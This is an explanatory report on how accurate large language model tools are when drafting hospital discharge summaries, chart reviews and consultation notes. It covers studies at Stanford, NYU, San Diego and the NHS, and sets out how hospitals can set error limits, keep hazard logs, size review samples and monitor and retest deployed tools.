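In the San Francisco inpatient study, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82. Reviewers would need to catch more than 37% of the model's errors to bring its summaries down to the physicians' average. If they missed two-thirds, as doctors did in the patient-message experiment, about 1.9 errors would remain per summary, slightly above that average.

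Reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the omissions. The model averaged 1.75 per summary and the physicians 0.86, so reviewers would have to restore more than half of the missing information to match the physicians. In the small trial of CARE by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians without the software's help found 50.4% of omissions. That trial used different documents. Its clinicians were also specifically checking for errors, so a doctor who skims a draft before signing it would probably find fewer.

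The calculation gives all errors equal weight, although some are more serious than others. It also only compares drafts with a hospital's current summaries, so it can't establish whether the drafts are safe.

### Links to the source

After their study, NYU Langone and the records company Epic changed the tool so that every fact in a draft links to the note it came from. A doctor who doubts a statement can then check it in seconds instead of searching the whole record.

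The best evidence for this approach comes from Duke University's health system. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a tool that searches a patient's record, writes an answer and links each claim to its source. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in random order. The average time was 37.6% shorter with Scout, at 6.0 minutes compared with 9.7.

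Senior doctors scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method the participants had used. Scout was non-inferior in accuracy, completeness and relevance, with a margin of half a point. The scorers had chosen patients they already knew, so they were better placed to notice mistakes than the senior doctors at NYU.

This is good evidence that staff can work faster with a tool like Scout without a noticeable loss of quality, but not that the links are the reason. Every answer from Scout had links, and the researchers had asked participants to verify their work. A direct test would give half the participants the same answers without links and count the errors each group left in.

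Links are also poorly suited to revealing some errors. A link from the invented patient's wrong apixaban dose would lead to the admission page, which does give 5 mg, rather than to the later note that reduced it. Similarly, a link from "bowel sounds normal" would lead to "BS normal". The missing warning about ibuprofen would have no link because there is no sentence to attach it to. Links should work best on pure inventions, which have no source to point to, but doctors in the paediatric trial already caught those errors most often.

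### Highlighted doubts, warnings and training

Software can also flag doubtful sentences. So far there is only weak evidence that this changes what clinicians do, since flags in the CARE trial made little difference to whether they edited a hallucinated sentence.

False alarms may be one reason clinicians miss errors. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for errors in Scout's answers, then checked some of the results by hand and found that the patient's chart supported most of the flagged claims. A doctor who looks up several highlighted sentences and finds them all correct may stop checking.

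A general warning that the draft may contain mistakes is easier to add, but doctors see the same warning on every draft, whether or not it contains any. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* calls for research on whether such warnings, or a formal statement that the doctor has checked the text, improve the final document.

These studies do not isolate the effect of training. The NYU residents were trained on a standard that rules out confabulations, yet they left more of them in the model's drafts than in the physicians' versions. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without the training. Scout's users watched a video and attended a 30-minute meeting, so training could explain part of their results too. In Seoul, the doctor who missed the invented splint was the least experienced,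 but that is a single error, and the Kyoto trial found no clear difference between junior and senior doctors.

Small argues that clinicians need to know which types of error a model makes. Based on the studies, they could start with wrongly expanded abbreviations, events in the wrong order and missing information. A hospital could build a short exercise from its own drafts, with known errors of each type, and repeat it a few months later to see whether doctors still find them.

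Careful checking also uses up some of the time that drafts save, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) points out about replies to patients. A hospital that expects a draft to halve writing time, as in Seoul, may leave its doctors too little time to check a long hospital record. NYU Langone plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians get the tool, and it will measure the quality of their notes and the time they spend on them.

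## What has been observed in hospitals and clinics

Several systems that researchers have observed in live use run on models newer than GPT-4, so their good results may not apply to a GPT-4-class model. Errors in live use are also harder to count than in retrospective studies, because usually nobody checks every draft against the patient's record.

### The Stanford pilot

In August 2025, Stanford Health Care began testing its own drafting tool, MedAgentBrief, on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in Redwood City, California. The tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google. For ten weeks, the unit's 11 physicians received an email every morning with a draft hospital course for each of their patients, which they could use, edit or ignore. According to TechTarget, the tool wrote 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and the physicians used a draft in 57% of those discharges.

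Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe how the tool writes a draft:

1. The model writes a first version from only two documents, the admission note and the latest progress note.
2. It reads the other progress notes in date order, adds anything important and tags each addition with the note it came from.
3. It checks the draft for unsupported claims, and software turns the tags into links to the notes.

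In an earlier test on 30 hospital stays, senior doctors chose three facts per stay that a good summary had to include. GPT-4o included 48% of these facts with a single prompt and 65% with the three steps. Reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally did better.

During the pilot, the physicians gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts.

| Physicians' verdict | Drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Contained an omission | 25 |
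| Contained an inaccuracy | 20 |
| Contained a hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Some possibility of mild harm | 11 |
| Likely to cause moderate harm | 1 |

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes the draft with the worst rating. The draft correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor might have assumed the tablets were the end of the treatment and let them run out. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, which shows how much these ratings depend on the reviewer.

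### Why the drafts left things out

epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives three causes for many of the omissions. Some events happened after the tool had written its overnight draft. Some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes that the tool read. In other cases, the model had the information but did not recognise it as important.

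A more capable model would help mainly with the last of these. If a scan result arrives at ten in the morning, no model can include it in a draft from the night before, so the hospital would have to generate a new draft when the doctor starts writing the summary. A model can report a biopsy result only if someone connects it to the system that holds the result.

The missing content was often a plan for a stable long-term condition, or doubt about the diagnosis. Leaving out the doubt could be more serious. If a draft shortens "probably pneumonia, but heart failure not ruled out" in the notes to "pneumonia", the next doctor has less reason to check the patient's heart. The physicians also counted details as omissions when a draft mentioned them but did not emphasise them enough, which stricter definitions would exclude.

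The researchers conclude that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that none changed immediate decisions about care. However, this conclusion can apply only to the omissions that somebody noticed.

### Burnout and time

The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 before the pilot to 1.20 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 4 where a score above 1.33 usually counts as significant burnout. Ten physicians answered both surveys. Burnout rose for two of them, and three reported a higher mental workload.

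The drop in scores is encouraging, but the pilot had no comparison group. A quieter ward in the autumn, or the attention from taking part in a study, could also have lowered them.

The physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, according to Stanford University. But in the record system's time logs, five of the seven physicians with earlier data to compare became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower. April Liang, one of the researchers, estimates that she takes 15 to 30 minutes to write a summary, so the largest saving was about a tenth to a fifth of that time.

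The researchers' explanation is that checking a draft feels like less effort than writing from scratch, which would also explain how burnout could improve when working time barely changed. Liang found the drafts most useful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft included a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the hospital stay, but the family doctor needed to know about it. The time logs and error counts would not measure that benefit.

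### What voluntary feedback misses

The physicians chose which drafts to rate, and they mostly rated the ones they used. They left 43% of all drafts out of the final discharge summary, but only 12 of the 100 rated drafts were unused. If they rejected drafts for being poor, the true omission rate could be well above 25%.

Suppose that 20% of the drafts they used had an omission, compared with 60% of those they rejected. The 100 rated drafts would then contain about 25 with an omission:

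88 × 20% + 12 × 60% ≈ 25.

But the rate across all discharges would be much higher:

57% × 20% + 43% × 60% ≈ 37%.

These rates are invented, and physicians may have ignored many drafts for other reasons, such as having already written the summary themselves. Feedback can also exaggerate the error rate, since annoyed doctors have more reason to fill in a form than satisfied ones. But doctors cannot report mistakes they miss, and in some of the editing experiments they missed most of them.

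Low response rates are common in live use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used software to draft 7,545 visit notes but evaluated only 356 (4.7%).

None of Stanford's 100 rated drafts was likely to cause severe harm, but even if these were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The unit also treated less seriously ill patients and had no trainee doctors, so the results may not apply to a busy teaching ward. Stanford used the tool for six months after the pilot, then turned it off in April 2026 before introducing a similar one from its records supplier. The pilot is therefore only indirect evidence about the tool its doctors use now.

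### Epic's chart summaries

Epic, Stanford's records supplier, also sells a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes for a doctor about to see the patient. The doctor does not sign this summary or send it to anyone, but may rely on it when choosing a treatment.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested an early version of an AI chart review tool at the University of California, San Diego, which ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023. In August and September 2024, before the hospital released the tool, ten physicians tried it on recent patients' records and commented on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false statements five times. One of the five was serious, because a patient's narrowed aortic valve was recorded in the summary as moderate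 when a heart specialist had described it as "severe".

Another 27 comments concerned technical limits. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own answer, and one physician complained that this left room for just two notes. This limit should cause fewer omissions in newer models. But the tool also left out facts from notes it had read, such as preparations for a kidney transplant. Kahl and colleagues suspect that Epic's single prompt for all departments contributed to this, because emergency doctors and family doctors need different details.

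In a larger study, posted on medRxiv in 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examined Epic's IP Insights tool in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries and used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient.

Reading only a small share of a patient's notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking, does not necessarily lose much information. A patient who has been ill for ten years might have 500 notes, and the 29 that the tool reads (5.8%) could include the last discharge summary and the latest letter from each specialist. Many of the others could repeat old text or record routine checks. But one unread note could describe a dangerous reaction to penicillin. Researchers could find out which is more typical by having doctors list the facts a summary must contain,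 as in Stanford's earlier test, and counting how many are missing because the tool did not read the right note.

The researchers built an automated hallucination detector that splits each summary into content units. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where its labels matched physicians' labels on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven per summary.

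Five summaries are too few to establish the detector's accuracy. They may not include the kinds of patient or error it handles badly, and the 295 units are not independent, because errors cluster. If 12% of units were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with physicians 88% of the time.

The detector disagreed with physicians on about 3% of units. If that held for all the summaries, the true hallucination rate would be between 8.7% (if every disagreement was a false alarm) and 14.8% (if every one was a missed hallucination). The uncertainty is larger than this range because the 3% comes from so little text. The result also depends on how strictly the detector treated inferences, since that strictness altered the rate almost fourfold in the test by Vachhani and colleagues.

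The tool's summaries also often changed in meaning when it regenerated them. Of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning, including 32.7% that were identical word for word. When the wording changed, the meaning changed in about 92% of cases, which suggests that the comparison counted even one added or missing detail as a change. Some changes would also be reasonable if new notes had arrived in the meantime. Still, two doctors who open the same chart may read different facts about the patient.

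In a survey of clinicians, 45.9% were comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification. If even half of the flagged units were wrong, each summary would contain three or four false statements, and these clinicians would be trusting the tool too much. Yesil Science instead presents the survey result as a lack of trust.

A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, could give better evidence about workload than Stanford's pilot, which had no comparison group. Its registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), describes 284 outpatient clinicians, half of whom get Epic's chart summaries while the rest work as usual. The trial was due to finish on 1 May 2026, but the registration was last updated in March and contains no results. The main outcome is how demanding clinicians find preparing for a visit, so the trial may provide little evidence about how often the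 summaries are wrong.

### Monitoring ChatEHR

Stanford's ChatEHR is a chat window inside the electronic health record. A clinician chooses which parts of a patient's record to load, then asks a question or requests a summary. The system can use models from several companies. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025, and 1,450 were using it by mid-January 2026, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026).

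*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford monitors its use of LLMs. About 30% of requests are for summaries. The team samples conversations, splits each summary into separate claims and compares each claim with the patient's record.

| Period | Summaries checked | Hallucinations per summary | Inaccuracies per summary | Summaries with at most one error of either kind |
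|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, pilot with about 150 users | 447 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 44% |
| September to December 2025, general release | 719 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 50% |

Error rates stayed about the same when the tool moved from enthusiastic volunteers to ordinary users, although they often rise in such a move. Summaries in the later period averaged 2.33 errors, but half had one error or none, so the other half must have averaged between 3.7 and 4.7.

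A manual review of the pilot summaries found that most errors were events in the wrong order, mixed-up numbers such as laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, or wrong inferences about the overall plan. In one type of mistake, the summary described tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. A doctor who did not know the patient would find most of these errors hard to spot, because the tests, numbers and people are all real.

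ChatEHR averaged 0.73 hallucinations per summary, while physicians reported hallucinations in 2% of drafts in the MedAgentBrief pilot at the same organisation. Much of this gap probably comes from how hallucinations were counted. Stanford checked every claim in the ChatEHR sample, whereas the pilot's physicians reported only what they noticed. Software checks can also produce false alarms, as GPT-4.1 did with Scout's answers, so the true rate for tools like these may lie between the two figures. Part of the gap may be real, since ChatEHR can summarise several years of records while MedAgentBrief covered a single stay. Neither of ChatEHR's counts includes omissions, the most common problem in both the pilot and the San Diego test.

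Only about 5% of users rate ChatEHR's answers with a thumbs up or down, and two-thirds of their ratings are positive. Answers with positive ratings can still contain errors. In San Diego, physicians sometimes gave a summary a good rating and then described a fault in their written comments.

Results also varied widely by task. Before building ChatEHR's chat window, Stanford tested two kinds of automatic summary. About two-thirds of the summaries written for doctors at an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one in eight of those written for nurses at the end of a shift. A hospital cannot assume that a system will work for one department because it works for another.

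Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat window could save $2.2 million of clinicians' time a year, assuming 100 daily users who each make three requests and save ten minutes per request, at $120 an hour. Physicians in the discharge summary pilot believed they saved close to ten minutes, but the logs showed three at most. At three minutes per request, the estimate would fall to about $0.7 million. Nobody has measured the ten-minute saving, though three minutes may be too low because searching a record is a different task from drafting a summary.

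Some benefits are hard to measure in minutes saved. One user had a lymph node sample that nearly 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led specialists to identify the cancer. This case shows what the tool can do, but a collection of success stories cannot show how often such cases occur.

### Errors that patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began investigating AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, after patients told its local branches that the software was putting errors in their records. The National Health Service in England uses 27 AI scribes, and the medicines regulator has not classified them as medical devices.

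Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes several of the cases. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe left out "null", so the patient was told of a serious condition that the test had not found. In another case, the scribe wrote that the doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had not prescribed or mentioned.

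The missing "null" is a negation and the Prozac instruction is a fabrication, as Asgari and colleagues define those terms. Researchers had already found both types of error in mock consultations, and these cases confirm that they also occur in real care and get past the clinician who is supposed to check the note. Fortune (2025) reported a similar failure with a different kind of AI tool at an NHS practice, where a false diagnosis entered a patient's record even though the rules required a clinician to review the output first.

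Patients can catch errors that doctors miss, because they were in the room and know which medicines they take. But an error leads to a complaint only if the patient sees the note, recognises the mistake and decides to report it. The number of complaints is therefore

number of notes × share with an error × share of those errors that patients notice and report.

The same number of complaints can result from very different error rates. If a million notes lead to 100 complaints, there were 200 errors (one per 5,000 notes) if patients report half of all errors, but 10,000 (one per 100 notes) if they report 1%. Complaints also over-represent mistakes that patients can recognise, such as an unfamiliar drug, and rarely reveal a missing test result that the patient never knew about.

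For Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), the polling company YouGov ran a representative survey of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Healthwatch gathered people's experiences separately, by asking members of the public to share them, so those cases are not necessarily representative.

Surveys of staff can be misread in a similar way. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who responded reported hallucinations in a scribe's output. That is the share of people who had seen one, not the share of notes that contained one. If 1% of notes had a hallucination and each clinician used the scribe for 60 notes, about 45% of clinicians would encounter at least one:

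1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

Clinicians' ratings of individual notes give a rough measure of how often the notes are accurate. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated the accuracy of 494 notes, giving 86.6% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 and 4.7% a 1 or 2. These ratings depend on what the clinicians noticed in their own notes.

More reports of errors are likely because ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, now lets healthcare providers report AI-related risks through its network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports could reveal new kinds of error sooner than a formal study would, but a rise in their number could mean either that the tools had become worse or that more people had learned how to report.

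Estimating an error rate requires checking a known number of outputs, including those that nobody complained about. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports such a check for a model that advises clinicians in Nairobi. Evaluators found hallucinations, defined as invented or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In 14 of the 50, the model misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In eight others, it misinterpreted a measurement, such as by flagging an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although such readings are expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

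## Setting and testing requirements before and after release

A published error rate is not enough to decide whether a hospital should use a tool, because the hospital's notes and the doctors checking the drafts will differ from those in the study, and the model will probably be newer. The hospital has to decide what the tool is for, which errors it will not accept and how it will look for them.

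The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends setting explicit "go/no-go thresholds" before release. They should be set before the results are known, because someone who has seen the results could choose a rule that makes the tool pass or fail. In the Dutch comparison, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers fully trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries and partly trusted another 11.6%. If the pass mark were 90%, the tool would fail if only full trust counted but pass with 96.9% if partial trust also counted.

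### Intended use and exclusions

For a discharge tool, a statement of intended use might read:

> The tool drafts the hospital course for adults leaving general medical wards after stays of up to 14 days. A doctor who treated the patient checks and signs every draft. The tool does not write the medication list.

The exclusions should follow from what the hospital has tested. If all its test patients stayed on one ward, it has no evidence about patients who moved between specialties. Software should also block drafts for excluded patients, because a busy doctor may use any draft that appears.

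The uses of chat tools are harder to define. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that the team deploying a general-purpose tool define its range of uses and assess safety across that range. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues found 849 clusters of medical tasks in ChatEHR's logs. Only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched the benchmarks that had guided their choice of models. A hospital can still test the most common tasks and tell staff which tasks it has not tested.

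### How a hazard log works

A hazard log is a running list of the ways a system could harm patients, with the severity, likelihood and control of each. In England, the standard DCB0129 covers this work for makers of health software, and DCB0160 covers it for the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Makers must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents. The hospital then assesses the risks of using the product on its own wards.

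The current versions of the clinical risk management standards are DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, and recent changes in the law allow future versions to impose a stricter duty to comply. Focus groups in 2025 wanted the standards to remain mandatory but found gaps, including in AI governance and monitoring after release. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

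The entry below is for the invented 82-year-old whose apixaban dose the doctors halved. The ratings are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The discharge summary leaves out a change to an anticoagulant (blood thinner) |
| Possible causes | The change came after the overnight draft; the tool cannot read pharmacy notes; the model treats the change as unimportant |
| Possible harm | The family doctor renews the old dose and the patient has a fatal bleed |
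| Existing controls | A doctor reads and signs every draft |
| Initial risk | Severity major, likelihood medium: not acceptable |
| Additional controls | Software copies the medication list from the prescribing system and blocks signing if the draft omits an anticoagulant change |
| Evidence required | No omission in 300 signed summaries for patients whose anticoagulant changed |
| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood low: acceptable with monthly checks |
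| Owner | Chief pharmacist |
| Valid for | Configuration 1.3; review after any change |

The severity stays major because a missed dose change is just as dangerous when it is rare. The controls only make it less likely. Suppose the model omits the change in 4% of these patients' drafts. If doctors catch half of the omissions, as clinicians without software help did in the CARE trial, 2% remain. If the software then catches 95% of those, the rate falls to 0.1%:

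4% × 50% × 5% = 0.1%.

This assumes that the software is as good at catching the omissions doctors miss as it is at catching other omissions. If the software and the doctor rely on the same incomplete medication list, they will miss the same omissions.

Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people on its training courses often interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" differently, which can affect the result. A team that has already lowered the initial likelihood because doctors check every draft cannot count that check again to lower the final rating.

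Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a log should track each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. If the apixaban entry changes from "not acceptable" to "acceptable", the log should show when it changed and what evidence supported the decision.

### Limits by severity and the 3/n rule

Setting a separate limit for each type of error, as in these invented examples, avoids treating a misspelt clinic name as seriously as a missing dose change.

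| Worst likely result | Highest acceptable rate in signed summaries | Reviews needed if no error appears |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent harm | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Temporary harm | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Inconvenience | 1 in 20 | 60 |

The last column comes from a simple rule. If a fraction p of summaries has a serious error, the chance of finding none in n independent summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

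(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3, and

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a hospital checks 100 summaries and finds no serious errors, it can exclude only serious error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 summaries with no serious errors. If one serious error appears, the hospital needs about 4,700 summaries to exclude the same rate, and if two appear, it needs about 6,300.

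The rule also assumes that reviewers find every serious error. If they find only half, the upper limit doubles to 6 ÷ n, so 100 summaries with no serious errors found rule out only rates above 6%. Clustering weakens the evidence further, because 3,000 summaries from one ward may repeat the same few situations, and they are weak evidence about a ward where doctors write their notes differently.

The work adds up quickly. At ten minutes per summary, the time physicians needed with the PDSQI-9 scale, 3,000 reviews would take 500 hours.

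### When to sample by risk

Random sampling is inefficient when the danger is concentrated in a small group. Suppose a hospital issues 50,000 summaries a year, 5,000 of them for patients whose anticoagulant changed. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 of these patients. If all 30 summaries were correct, the hospital could rule out only omission rates above roughly 10% in that group.

If it instead reviewed 300 summaries from the anticoagulant group and found no omissions, it could rule out an omission rate above 1% in that group, or more than 50 affected patients a year. Random sampling would take about 3,000 reviews to give the same assurance. Long stays, care by several specialties and test results pending at discharge are other reasons to sample a group more heavily.

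A hospital still needs some random reviews, because they can reveal hazards that nobody thought to list. It must also weight the groups correctly when it estimates an overall rate. If 300 high-risk summaries contain six serious errors and 300 others contain none, the combined sample has an error rate of 1%. But the high-risk group makes up only a tenth of all summaries, so the best estimate for the whole hospital is

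10% × 2% + 90% × 0% = 0.2%.

### Local records, privacy and patient groups

Local testing shows how the tool handles the hospital's own abbreviations, templates and missing information. The hospital should test the tool on records that nobody used to improve the prompt. Imperial did this in its first study, but with too few cases to support a decision about release. The hospital should also give the model only what was in the record when the doctor would have needed the draft, because including results filed a week later will make the tool look better than it is.

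Redacting records to meet privacy rules can distort these tests, because a model may fill the gaps with guesses, as GPT-4 did in the San Francisco emergency study. Testing the model on unredacted records inside the hospital's own system avoids this, but the hospital then has to prove that the system is secure.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which includes health systems and technology companies, describe many of the necessary safeguards in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. These include encryption, access controls, sharing only the minimum data necessary, and contracts that limit how a supplier may use the data. A hospital can test some of these safeguards. For example, it could put a distinctive invented detail in one test patient's record and search for it in other patients' drafts. It could also check that staff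 cannot use the tool to open a record they have no right to see.

A model can perform well on average but worse for some patients. Joyce and colleagues cite research in which algorithms for predicting sepsis and other risks underestimated the danger to non-white patients. These algorithms were not language models, but a version of GPT-5 also treated patient groups differently in Gandhi and Balas's test. Speech tools can also fail before any summary exists. Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored article by a doctor who works for the scribe company Heidi, describes patients in Rotherham who could not make a surgery's AI phone line understand them. Some gave up and went to the surgery in person.

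Small patient groups need extra test cases. If 5% of 300 test patients needed an interpreter, there would be only 15 of them, and 15 error-free summaries would rule out only error rates above about 18%. The hospital could add more of these patients or make copies of one record that differ only in the patient's stated ethnicity, occupation or preferred language. Any important difference between the drafts beyond the model's usual variation would come from that detail. Copies would miss some problems, because a consultation through an interpreter may produce shorter notes, and only real records would show how the tool performs on those.

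### Silent running and staged release

In a silent run, the tool drafts summaries from live records without showing the drafts to the treating doctors. The doctors write their own summaries as usual, and reviewers compare the two. The run would reveal problems that may not appear with old, complete records, such as the late events and unconnected results that MedAgentBrief missed. It cannot show how well doctors correct drafts, because they never see them.

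Some testing has to wait for a limited release. Stanford opened ChatEHR's chat window to 15 users in January 2025 and expanded the pilot to about 150 by June. In August, Shah and colleagues presented the findings to the hospital's leaders, who approved the general release that began in September. Before using it, users had to watch a training video that stressed checking the output.

Each stage should have a pass mark. A hospital might start with one ward, where a second clinician checks every signed summary. It could move to five wards if serious errors stay below the limit, and reduce the checks as evidence accumulates, though some wards may never qualify.

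### Monitoring and stopping

Voluntary complaints miss most errors, so the hospital needs to check regular samples of the model's output as well as provide an easy way to report problems. Duke Health added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reporting system, so staff do not have to learn a separate one. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer from the AI team joins the usual investigation. Errors that nobody recognises will still go unreported.

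Software can review far more summaries than people can. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, trained models on 1,876 summaries that clinicians had graded, then applied them to 107,000. The models agreed well with the clinicians and revealed trends that ordinary sampling had missed. But they checked for good content in particular fields, which is common, rather than for rare dangerous errors. If 50 of 50,000 summaries contained a serious error, a checker that caught 95% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the other summaries would raise about 2,500 false alarms, more than 50 for every error it caught.

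Before anything goes wrong, the hospital should decide when it would stop using the model. Suppose it tolerates one serious error per 1,000 summaries, reviews 300 a month and considers two stopping rules.

| Pause the tool after | Chance of pausing within a year if the rate stays at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of pausing in the first month if it rises to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two serious errors in a month | 36% | 80% |
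| Three serious errors in a month | 4% | 58% |

The stricter rule is reasonable if doctors can easily go back to writing summaries themselves. It is more disruptive if they have come to depend on the tool, which is one reason Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow in advance. The hospital should stop the affected use immediately after a death or a near miss with an obvious cause, whatever the monthly count. For example, if the prescribing system stops sending anticoagulant changes, one error is enough to show that the control has failed.

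### Approving a configuration and retesting it

A hospital should approve the whole configuration: the model version and its settings, the prompt, any documents the model retrieves, and the model's connection to the patient record. Changing any of these can change the errors the model makes, as changing only the instructions did in experiments by Asgari and colleagues.

Suppliers can force users to switch models by retiring the one they use, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o. Contracts should therefore require notice of model changes and enough time to test the new version before the old one is retired.

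| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The full local test, including high-risk cases, patient groups and repeated runs, then a short silent run |
| New prompt or settings | The full local test, because fixing one error can cause another |
| New guideline in the retrieval collection | Questions about that guideline and related ones; confirm that the old edition no longer appears |
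| New connection to the record | Whether every required note and result reaches the model, then a sample of summaries |
| New ward or patient group | A local test on that ward's or group's records |

Stanford's team does part of this for ChatEHR's automated tasks. They keep a set of cases with clinician-checked answers and rerun it whenever a supplier updates or retires a model. They also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' records, which can reveal missing data even when the model has not changed.

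Running the old and new versions on the same records shows which errors the new version fixed and which it introduced. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 24 of 300 drafts and the new one in 16. The new version might have fixed 14 errors and introduced six. The improvement could still be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if neither version were better. The six new errors also need attention. If all six involve anticoagulants, the hospital may reasonably reject the new version even though it makes fewer errors overall.

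A hospital still needs to retest when it switches to a newer model, because newer models are generally better but may not improve on a particular hazard. For example, without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at rejecting invented medical details.

### What current guidance covers

None of the main guidance gives a hospital a complete set of requirements.

| Guidance | What it covers | What the hospital still has to decide |
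|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and training | Error limits and sample sizes |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Independent, published audits after large-scale release, among other recommendations | Error limits for its own use |
| TRIPOD-LLM | What researchers should report about a study of a language model | Whether the tool is good enough to use |

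The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is the most practical of the three for a hospital. It advises asking suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they will test it on a representative local sample. It also recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with documentation. A tool that drafts discharge summaries does both, because family doctors base treatment on the summaries. A hospital that classed it only as a documentation tool could check it too rarely.

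CHAI followed the guidance with eight playbooks on 27 May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification about a week later. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification covers how an organisation uses AI and does not validate individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. Its certification is evidence that it has a process for managing AI, but not that any particular tool has a low error rate.

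WHO's 2024 guidance covers large multimodal models, which can work with images or sound as well as text. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the guidance calls on governments to require independent audits after large-scale release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Such audits could reveal problems that no single hospital has enough patients to detect. The first hospitals to use a tool still need their own tests, because the audits would come too late for them.

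TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for researchers, requires details such as the model's name, version, training date and any extra training, according to *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. A hospital needs these to judge whether a published result applies to its own configuration, but authors often leave out important details. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used the checklist to assess studies of kidney medicine and found that many omitted the prompts and few discussed fairness or practical deployment. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* argues that TRIPOD-LLM does not adequately cover medical summaries and offers a separate checklist for them. The paper also cites a review in which only 7% of studies tested their results on outside data.

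### Can small hospitals do this?

One objection is that only large teaching hospitals can carry out such testing. A hospital with 2,000 discharges a year would need 18 months to produce 3,000 summaries, and 500 hours of review could take one doctor more than 12 working weeks. Joyce and colleagues warn of an "AI divide" in which hospitals with fewer resources fall behind.

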